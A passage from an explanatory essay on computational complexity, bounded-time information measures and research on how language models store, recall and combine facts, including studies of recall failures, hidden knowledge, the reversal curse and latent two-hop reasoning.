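Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources needed to solve problems, measures this asymmetry by running time, or how the number of steps grows with the size n of the question. A method is efficient if the number of steps stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives about 2<sup>n<sup>1/3</sup></sup> steps for the fastest known way to factor an n-digit number on an ordinary computer, a step count that eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

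This standard is rough because it counts an algorithm that takes n<sup>10000</sup> steps as efficient, though it is useless, and one that takes 1.00000001<sup>n</sup> steps as inefficient, though it would often be quick. Aaronson replies that such cases are rare in practice. Another advantage of the standard is that an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm is still efficient.

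In complexity theory, P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can recognise, even if finding them is hard. Factoring is in NP because anyone can multiply the proposed factors, and so is a large sudoku, because anyone can check the completed grid. The factors and the grid are certificates, short pieces of evidence that let someone check an answer far faster than they could find it. Every problem in P is also in NP. If the two classes were equal, every problem with easily checked solutions would have an efficient method for finding them. Aaronson reported that essentially all complexity theorists assume the classes differ, although nobody had proved it.

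A computer can check a mathematical proof of n symbols line by line, but to find one by brute force, it might have to try 2<sup>n</sup> strings of symbols. For n = 1000, that is about 10<sup>301</sup> strings, far more than any computer could try. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann to ask whether a much faster search was possible. He said that if a machine could find proofs in about n² steps, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. His question became the problem of whether P equals NP.

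Some hard questions have answers that are also hard to check. Complexity theorists have proved that perfect play in chess, generalised to boards of any size, takes more than polynomial time. Nobody knows a short certificate for the claim that White can force a win from a given position on such a board, so checking the claim may require repeating the search.

### Knowing as having a fast algorithm

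We can say that someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge if she has an internal algorithm for answering a large, perhaps unlimited, range of questions about it. Aaronson suggests adding to this account of knowledge a requirement that the algorithm answer them in a reasonable amount of time.

Aaronson supports this with an example about prime numbers. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2<sup>43112609</sup> − 1, whose digits would fill about 30,000 pages. He then defines p′ as the first prime larger than that. Exactly one number fits this definition, and a simple program that tests each larger number in turn is guaranteed to find it. Yet nobody would accept p′ as a new record. Aaronson explains that we have an algorithm that writes out the digits of 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but no comparably fast algorithm that provably outputs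 the next prime.

He points out that, by this criterion, p′ would count as known once somebody proved Cramér's conjecture, even if nobody had calculated any of its digits. The conjecture states that the gaps between consecutive primes are always small, so a proof would show that the search for the next prime is efficient. Counting p′ as known in this case fits the idea that knowledge is an ability, but it is quite different from what people ordinarily mean by the word.

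We can assume that people's abilities combine without making people omniscient. Someone who can compute f and g efficiently can surely compute f(x) + g(x) efficiently too, and in 1965 Alan Cobham found axioms for efficient computation that allow such combinations without implying that everything can be computed efficiently. In the version that Aaronson presents, constant functions and basic operations such as addition and multiplication are efficiently computable. If f and g are efficiently computable, so are f(g(x)) and the pair of f(x) and g(x). Another axiom allows f to be applied about log<sub>2</sub> k times, given a counter k, provided that f never makes a number longer. The "smash function" allows more repetitions by turning an n-bit number into one of about n² bits, which can serve as a larger counter. The axioms leave out exponentiation because x<sup>y</sup> can have too many digits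 to write down.

The functions that can be built by applying these axioms a finite number of times are exactly those that a computer can compute in polynomial time. An agent with all of these abilities still can't play perfect chess on boards of every size and, as far as anyone knows, can't factor large numbers.

Ordinary logical closure ignores the length of a proof, but combining methods increases the running time. If one method turns n bits into n² bits and the next takes time proportional to the cube of its input's length, the total is about n⁶ steps, and no finite number of such combinations grows as fast as 2<sup>n</sup>. On this account, someone can know how to multiply without knowing how to factor, which is why she can confirm the factors of 1591 more easily than she can find them.

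Complexity theory describes infinite families of questions, but people usually want the answer to just one. Aaronson gives the example of whether 432,150 is composite. This question belongs to the family of questions about whether any large integer is composite, which people find hard, and also to an easy family limited to integers that end in 0. Whether someone knows the answer depends on which family she recognises. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take some 10<sup>60</sup> steps, but because this number is fixed, the theory gives no grounds for calling the computation inefficient.

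The 600-digit number from the first section makes the problem worse, because a very short program exists that prints its two prime factors and finishes at once. We have no way to tell which program it is. Aaronson's account also has trouble explaining learning, since an agent who already has every efficient ability has no new algorithm to acquire. He replies that she may have an ability without knowing that she has it, and admits that this calls for a further account of knowledge about algorithms. He thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, but that it does solve a limiting case, in which the questions grow without bound.

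### Questions with no general method

Some families of questions have no algorithm that can answer them all. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether a formal system proves it, disproves it, or leaves it undecided.

A standard version of the argument concerns computer programs. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

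A program's text and input determine whether it ever stops. If it does, anyone who waits long enough will see it stop. A proof can sometimes show that a program will never stop, but no single method finds such a proof in every case. The same is true of whether a program ever carries out some dangerous instruction. No general procedure can therefore decide whether code is safe to run, although people can prove that many individual pieces of code are safe.

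### Information that computation creates

Running time measures how much computation it takes to reach a conclusion. A measure of information would instead describe how much of the conclusion a reasoner still lacks. The two standard measures of information can't do this, because neither can grow when a computer only processes data it already has.

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process:

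H(X) = Σ P(x) log<sub>2</sub> (1/P(x)).

A deterministic function f gives each input exactly one output, so applying it to a random variable X cannot increase entropy, and H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Combining that program with a program for f gives a program that prints f(x), so K(f(x)) can exceed K(x) by at most the length of the program for f, plus a constant.

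Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that these results describe machine learning poorly. By either measure, AlphaZero, which learned chess from its rules without human games, would have learned almost nothing. They attribute this problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited time, and they propose measures for an observer with limited time.

Let T be a time limit. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the possible data and run within T, choose the program P that minimises

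|P| + E[log<sub>2</sub> (1/P(X))].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to record the data given the program. If P* is the best program, its length |P*| is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can usefully extract. The second term for P* is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

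A long string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives each outcome a probability of one half. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly n for any observer limited to polynomial time. A deterministic program has thus created close to n − k bits that the observer can't predict. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which is widely believed but unlikely to be proved soon, because a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

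Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version of time-bounded entropy, which is the most useful one here. If premises X fully determine a conclusion Y, the Shannon entropy of Y given X is zero, but the time-bounded entropy of Y given X can be large. It measures how much of the conclusion is still unpredictable to someone who has the premises and limited time to work on them.

They tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on itself and its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues used rows of 64 cells with random starting values and ran a rule for 48 steps. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, on a dataset of 100 million tokens for each rule. The results were very different for three rules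 that are about equally simple:

| Rule | A cell becomes 1 if | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | its left neighbour is 0 | Reaches the best predictions quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | None | High | Close to none |
| 54 | exactly one of these is true: the cell is 1; at least one neighbour is 1 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

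Rule 15 is easy because it only shifts and inverts the row, and the inversions cancel out after 48 steps. Under rule 54, recognisable patterns form and interact, so a model can keep improving by learning about them. The models learned nothing under rule 30, although the first row completely determined the final one.

These values depend on what kind of observer makes the predictions. The definition considers all programs that run within the time limit. A program of a few lines could predict every row perfectly by applying rule 30 to 64 cells 48 times, which takes only 3,072 cell updates. Finzi and colleagues can't search all programs, so they estimate both quantities from neural networks. The high entropy of rule 30 therefore applies to networks trained to give the final row directly. The estimates of epiplexity are also rough. The simpler of two methods uses the area under the training curve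 and above its final level. It typically gives values several times larger than the more rigorous method, though the two mostly rank datasets alike.

In another experiment, they trained some models to predict the final row of rule 54 directly and others to produce the intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct models did better. Above a certain threshold, the models that produced the intermediate rows suddenly became the better choice, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. This is probably because these models had learned the rule itself, which is much shorter than a list of the patterns it generates.

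In an experiment that comes closer to measuring distance, Finzi and colleagues hid the first h cells of a 32-cell starting row and trained a model to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. As the model works along the new row, the cells it has already seen narrow down what the hidden ones must have been. Its average error settled at h bits, which is the amount of information that was missing. But the computing power needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h. This would be expected if the model had to try all 2<sup>h</sup> ways of filling the gap, since each additional hidden cell would double the work.

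### Where the line falls

Each of these measures has a setting that somebody has to choose: the depth k in the logical hierarchy, the number of steps that counts as reasonable in complexity theory, and the time limit T in the work on epiplexity. With a higher setting, more conclusions count as inferable. None of the three theories provides a value that separates inferable answers from those that need computation, and they can give different results for the same case, such as the ten thousand "if" sentences at depth 0.

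Rule 30 shows how gradual the change can be. In one experiment, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned to predict the result of eight steps of the rule as accurately as possible. In another, with 48 steps and rows of a different size, the models learned nothing. The rule is the same at every step, so any boundary between 8 and 48 steps depends on the network and its training.

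The distinction is still useful because some answers are far from the boundary on any realistic budget. No plausible choice of k or T makes the factors of the 600-digit number a short inference for an ordinary computer. For answers closer to the boundary, the classification is meaningful only if the reasoner's budget is stated. For a language model, the stated budget includes whether the model must reply immediately or may write out its steps first.

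## Stored answers and failures of recall

The amount of computation available to a model can affect whether it answers correctly, even when the question needs no reasoning. The British band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model that has this fact in its weights may still fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band first played there. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't distinguish this failure from that of a model that never learned the fact, because it counts both as wrong.

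In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a language model never stored (empty shelves) from facts that it stored but can't produce (lost keys). They studied 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Calderon and Yona (2026) summarised the results in a Google blog post that August.

### Encoding, recall and recognition

The team took the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, because developers very probably include Wikipedia in pretraining data. An automated pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out facts that link two entities, wrote questions about them and discarded any fact with an ambiguous question. The resulting benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

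Two of the ten questions test *encoding*, meaning whether the fact is in the weights. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, it receives the same passage followed by a direct question. Four more test *recall* without the passage. The model has to name the bassist in two of these and, in the reverse direction, the band Paterson formed in the other two. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions and test *recognition*.

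Each model answered every question eight times. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out answers too vague to mark. A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. It *knows* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions. The models answered both immediately and after "thinking", which here means writing a chain of thought first. Only immediate answers count towards encoding, because a model with time to think might work the fact out from other facts.

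These definitions give five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for three of the models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
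| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts even though they had encoded them. With thinking, these failures fell to 11% and 12%.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the two are defined. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all of four tests. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66% of them. This is only a rough illustration, because real answers about the same fact are not independent. A model that usually passes one question about a fact and usually fails another still has trouble retrieving that fact.

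In the Gemma 3 family, larger models stored more facts and also recalled a larger share of what they stored. As the models grew from 1 billion weights to 27 billion, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, and recall failures fell from 91% of encoded facts to 41%. Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more without necessarily recalling better, and recall failures did rise from 13% to 32% of all facts. But the smallest model had few recall failures by that measure because it had encoded so few facts.

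Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors about rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. These results suggest that many such facts are in the weights, although the stricter test for recall probably magnifies the difference.

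### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know. It recovered far fewer of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and Yona put this share at 5–15%, the paper's text gives an upper limit of 20%, and its detailed results imply about 19% for GPT-5 mini.

It is surprising that thinking helps, since none of these facts needs to be derived. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking may make the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It may let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it may help the model retrieve the fact itself.

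Variety can't be the main reason that models trained to think improved, because thinking also increased the number of questions on which nearly all eight of their answers were right. By contrast, prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right consistently, so variety may explain much of their improvement.

Inference is harder to rule out. Without recalling the gig, a model could infer the right answer from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues think retrieval is the simpler explanation, partly because inference should also help with facts that a model hasn't encoded. But they acknowledge that a model without a given fact may lack the related facts too. The comparison also includes few unencoded facts, only about 100 for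 GPT-5 and about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning brings out answers to simple factual questions that a model would otherwise almost never give. They also found that false statements in the chain of thought make a false final answer more likely. A model's own text seems to work as a cue that can mislead the model when the text is wrong.

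Models do not always make the best use of reasoning when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recall facts better when explicitly prompted to think step by step, although they need no such prompt for mathematics or coding. Any text that leads the model to the fact can help, even if it is not a logical argument.

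### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A different method looks inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of an answer by how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Take a question, a set of candidate answers and a method S of scoring them. Then

K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

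K is 1 if the scoring method ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. The method can be external, using only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or internal, using its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method gives a higher average K than any external one.

One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones formed eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01, and these probabilities ranked 3 of the 8 pairs correctly. When the researchers asked the model whether each candidate was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, it ranked 5 pairs correctly. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from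 the model's activations whether an answer is correct, ranked all 8 correctly.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal score was higher than the best external score in all three models, by 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 40%. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the gap was 12.5%.

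For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. For 7.2%, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%. These missing answers limit how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy was 32.0% when the correct answer was always among the candidates.

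Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no subject or answer from the training questions appeared in the test questions, which reduced the risk that the probe had learned the facts during its own training. The probe is also a linear classifier, so it can do little computation of its own.

But ranking is a form of recognition, and someone has to supply the answer first. Passing such a test for the factors of a 600-digit number would not be evidence that a model had stored them, because anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. No such calculation identifies the maker of a bus, so a model that reliably picks the right maker must have some relevant information in its weights, though perhaps not the full fact. For instance, knowing that a B58 is a bus would be enough to reject BMW's engine division.

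### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and descriptions of them, then fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for one group of celebrities, and the description always came first for another. When a model was prompted with the description of a celebrity from the first group, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

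The reversal curse depends partly on how a model is trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on one of the reversed tasks, but GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that more data won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in a training set of trillions of tokens. They had more success training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within each name in their original order.

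Calderon and colleagues propose that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, meaning that models have the association in both directions but can't always produce the answer. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and thinking reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than those in the original direction for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine.

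The multiple-choice results don't establish this. When the question mentions Bobby Paterson and one of the options is Love and Money, the model could start from the band, recall its bassist, and check that he matches, using only the original direction. Thinking might work similarly if the model lists some Scottish bands and checks the members of each. Answering the reverse question would then take a small search, like finding a name in a phone book when you have only the number.

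The two experiments do not contradict each other. Berglund and colleagues controlled the order in which the parts of each invented fact appeared in training. Facts on Wikipedia often appear on other pages too, sometimes in the opposite order, so a model may have learned many of them in both orders.

### Did the cue help the model remember or guess?

The passages in the encoding test could also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to filter out facts that were easy to guess. For example, their instructions reject "Iran" as the completion of a sentence that describes the location of the Strait of Hormuz and gives its Persian name. But they accept a passage about a stadium in Athens that fell into disuse in the 4th century and, after refurbishment, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics". A model that knew only that those games took place in Athens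 could complete this passage without having stored anything about the stadium.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the passages alone rarely reveal the answer. A larger model could still guess better, because it has more background knowledge to combine with the clues in the passages.

It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Let s be the share of facts that a model really has stored, and g the chance that it passes the encoding test on a fact it has not stored. If it always passes on stored facts, the measured share is e = s + (1 − s)g, and so

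s = (e − g)/(1 − g).

For GPT-5, e is 0.953, so s is 0.94 if g is 0.2 and still 0.91 if g is 0.5. The finding that GPT-5 stores most of these facts is therefore fairly safe, but the estimate of recall failures is less so. If g is 0.5, GPT-5 would have correctly guessed about 4.7% of all the facts without having stored them. If it then failed the recall questions on all of these, they would make up more than a third of the 12.2% counted as recall failures.

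Researchers could measure g directly by using invented facts. They could write Wikipedia-style passages about people who do not exist and train only one of two copies of a model on them. If only that copy could complete a passage, the cue would have revealed something stored. If both copies could, the cue would just have helped them guess.

A model can also complete a passage correctly because it memorised the sentence. It may then finish the passage about Love and Money and still be unable to say who the bassist was. Better prompts may not be enough to fix this. Calderon and colleagues suggest several remedies besides thinking, including adding question-and-answer pairs to the pretraining data to give the model other ways to reach the fact. They also note that their results cover only single, relatively prominent facts from Wikipedia, and that they varied only the wording and direction of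 the questions.

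## Inference a model makes without writing out steps

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. A model that writes out its reasoning can write Lennon's name and then use it to find his wife, but a model that has to answer immediately must find Lennon and then Ono within the layers of a single forward pass. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the intermediate answer, Lennon, the bridge entity.

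### Two lookups in one pass

A layer can use the results of earlier layers but not those of later ones. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced many questions of this kind through six open models with 32 to 80 layers. To find out what a model had computed by a given layer, they copied its activations at that layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the activations represent. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that it had identified him by that layer.

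The prompt in the example was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity typically became readable at the word "Imagine", and the final answer became readable some layers later at the last word, "is". These are the figures for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

| | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable | In 46% of cases, from layer 8.9 on average | In 46% of cases, from layer 11.9 |
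| Final answer readable | In 74% of cases, from layer 13.5 | In 40% of cases, from layer 17.2 |

The model could answer both single questions behind each two-hop question it got wrong. But it found the bridge entity three layers later than in the questions it got right, and Biran and colleagues suspect that the remaining layers sometimes lacked the second fact. Four of the six models showed this delay, while the other two found the bridge entity slightly earlier in the questions they got wrong.

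To test their explanation, the researchers copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue, which in effect gave the model extra layers. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. They needed the right answer to identify that choice, so the figure shows how many failures extra layers might repair, not how many a model could repair by itself.

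In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain why the position of the facts should matter. If a model stores the fact about *Imagine* in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's wife in layer 10, it identifies Lennon too late in the forward pass to look up his wife in layer 10. If facts were spread randomly over the layers, the order would be right half the time. Models should then answer about half of all two-hop questions correctly if order were the only obstacle, or more if they store some facts in several places.

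In longer questions, the final answer can become readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity in the chain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops in two models. On the four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They found no such inversion in two-hop questions. They suggest that early layers recall many entities related to the words of the question, and later layers select among them. If so, some correct answers to long questions are closer to educated guesses than to step-by-step deductions.

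### Facts that never appeared together

Questions about the real world are a poor test of inference, because the training data may already link a question's subject to its answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because that name often appears near Johansson's, without working out that she was born in 1984. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Even in the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used a shortcut to Austin as well as the route through Texas.

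Balesni and colleagues avoided shortcuts by inventing the facts. They made up 693 trios, such as Russ, his wife Hay, and Showing, the city where Hay was born. They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each trio's two facts in separate documents, using 30 different wordings. For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, to teach the models to combine the facts. They tested the models on the combined questions about the other 243 trios.

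The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they scored no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure probabilities, the right city was about as probable as one picked at random from the other answers. The researchers then trained Llama to store the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones. It still failed, so storing the facts in the wrong order across layers can't be the whole problem.

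The models did better when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated trios. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. Llama learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions, or roughly a third of those for which it recalled both facts. Because no web page connects Nadia to Odersky, these answers are good evidence of inference within a forward pass.

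Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made such a difference. They suggest that when a model learns that Russ married Hay, it learns to represent Hay in a form suited to outputting her name, and that this form may not work for looking up another fact about her.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by training a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbols. The training data contained every individual fact but used only some of them in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was one of those used in two-hop questions during training. Otherwise it always failed, even though it had found the right bridge entity by layer 5. When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only turn it into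 a word. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up a fact that appears in training only by itself.

This may also explain the results for Scala. Ordinary text contains many sentences in which the creator of a language is the second step, so pretraining could have made that fact available to the upper layers, but nothing had made Hay's birthplace available there. Neither paper tests this explanation in the models that Balesni and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem in their small transformer by running the same four layers twice instead of eight different ones. The weights that perform the first lookup can then perform the second, and the model succeeded on all four types of question.

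### Conclusions that training itself draws

Some inferences require far more than two facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but the fine-tuning data did not include its real name. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't simply match them to memorised figures.

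The distance to one city leaves a circle of possible locations, so fixing a point takes several distances. After fine-tuning the models on about 5,000 examples for each unnamed place, the researchers asked what city it was, without letting the models write out any reasoning. Averaged over ten fine-tuned models and five cities, the models answered correctly 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a food commonly eaten in the unnamed city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57%.

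In another task, each training document reported flips of a coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models' stated probabilities were not very accurate, but researchers could use them to tell which of the two coins a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Other models, trained only on input-output pairs, could write down the function that connected the inputs to the outputs, at least when it was simple.

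The fine-tuned models probably made this inference during training, through thousands of small adjustments to their weights, and only had to look up the result when questioned. The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents directly in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned on them. Without written reasoning, that model essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models recalled the documents and combined them within one forward pass.

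"City 50337 is Paris" is therefore hard to classify. It is not a stored answer, because no document stated it, but the model may retrieve it in much the same way by the time someone asks. A model can give an answer in one pass that it could not work out in one pass, if it already worked it out during training. The study also aimed to find out whether removing a dangerous fact from the training data is enough to keep a model from learning it, and these results suggest that it may not be. However, the fine-tuning data consisted of thousands of examples of one narrow kind, and evidence scattered through ordinary web text would be harder to combine.

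*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates which pretraining documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, to factual questions and simple mathematical ones. For factual questions, the influential documents were mostly different for each question and often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, they usually did not contain the answer, but the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type. For example, a page that demonstrates how to calculate the slope of a line can help with any question about slopes. The study covers only a sample of the pretraining data, so an answer missing from the sample could still have been elsewhere in the data. Even so, the results support the distinction between a stored answer and one that a model produces by applying a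 stored method.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists have tried to determine which problems a transformer with ideal weights could solve in one pass by comparing it with a circuit, a network of simple gates. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth, the length of the longest chain of gates, is fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which is whether more than half of a gate's inputs are 1. Since the depth is fixed, the extra gates for a longer input can only work in parallel.

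Such circuits can add or multiply two numbers of any length and sort a list. Checking the proposed factors of the 600-digit number is therefore a shallow computation in this sense, but finding them apparently requires a deeper one.

Balesni and colleagues credit William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal with proving that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about such transformers place them in this class. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives an example of a problem that is probably outside it, which is to decide whether a list of links between points contains a route from one given point to another. The route may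 be as long as the list, and nobody knows how to determine in a fixed number of parallel steps whether one exists.

The word "probably" is necessary because complexity theorists have proved few of the separations that they believe in:

- They have proved that majority gates matter. Fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size without them can't even tell whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, which is easy in TC<sup>0</sup>.
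- They have proved that perfect play in chess on boards of any size is outside P, and so also outside TC<sup>0</sup>, because P contains every problem in TC<sup>0</sup> that a transformer of this kind can solve.
- They believe, but have not proved, that P is larger than TC<sup>0</sup>. Nobody has even ruled out that TC<sup>0</sup> contains all of NP, and with it factoring.

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth, because every token the model writes starts another pass through the layers. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers, again with logarithmic precision, can solve exactly the problems in P when the chain's length is polynomial in the length of the input.

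Proofs of this kind typically have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each new token records the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves in one step. To carry out the next step, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, then looks back for the symbol last written there. A longer computation therefore needs a longer chain of tokens. If the chain's length is proportional to the input length n, an idealised transformer can compute every function that takes linear time, but none that takes more than about n² steps.

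These theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length, so they don't rule out a particular 100-layer model answering a particular 50-word question. Balesni and colleagues doubt that the bounds matter much in practice for the largest models. The theorems also don't explain why GPT-4o couldn't name the birthplace of Russ's wife, because two lookups need only a small, fixed number of layers.

Even when a task is within TC<sup>0</sup>, training may not find the right weights. Adding two long numbers is within TC<sup>0</sup>, but Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that transformers get worse at addition as the numbers get longer. They also describe an experiment in which other researchers trained a model on arithmetic while gradually deleting its written steps, until it needed only a small fraction of them. Such training can move computation from the written steps into the forward pass, though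 perhaps only because much of arithmetic can be done in parallel.

### How far present models get

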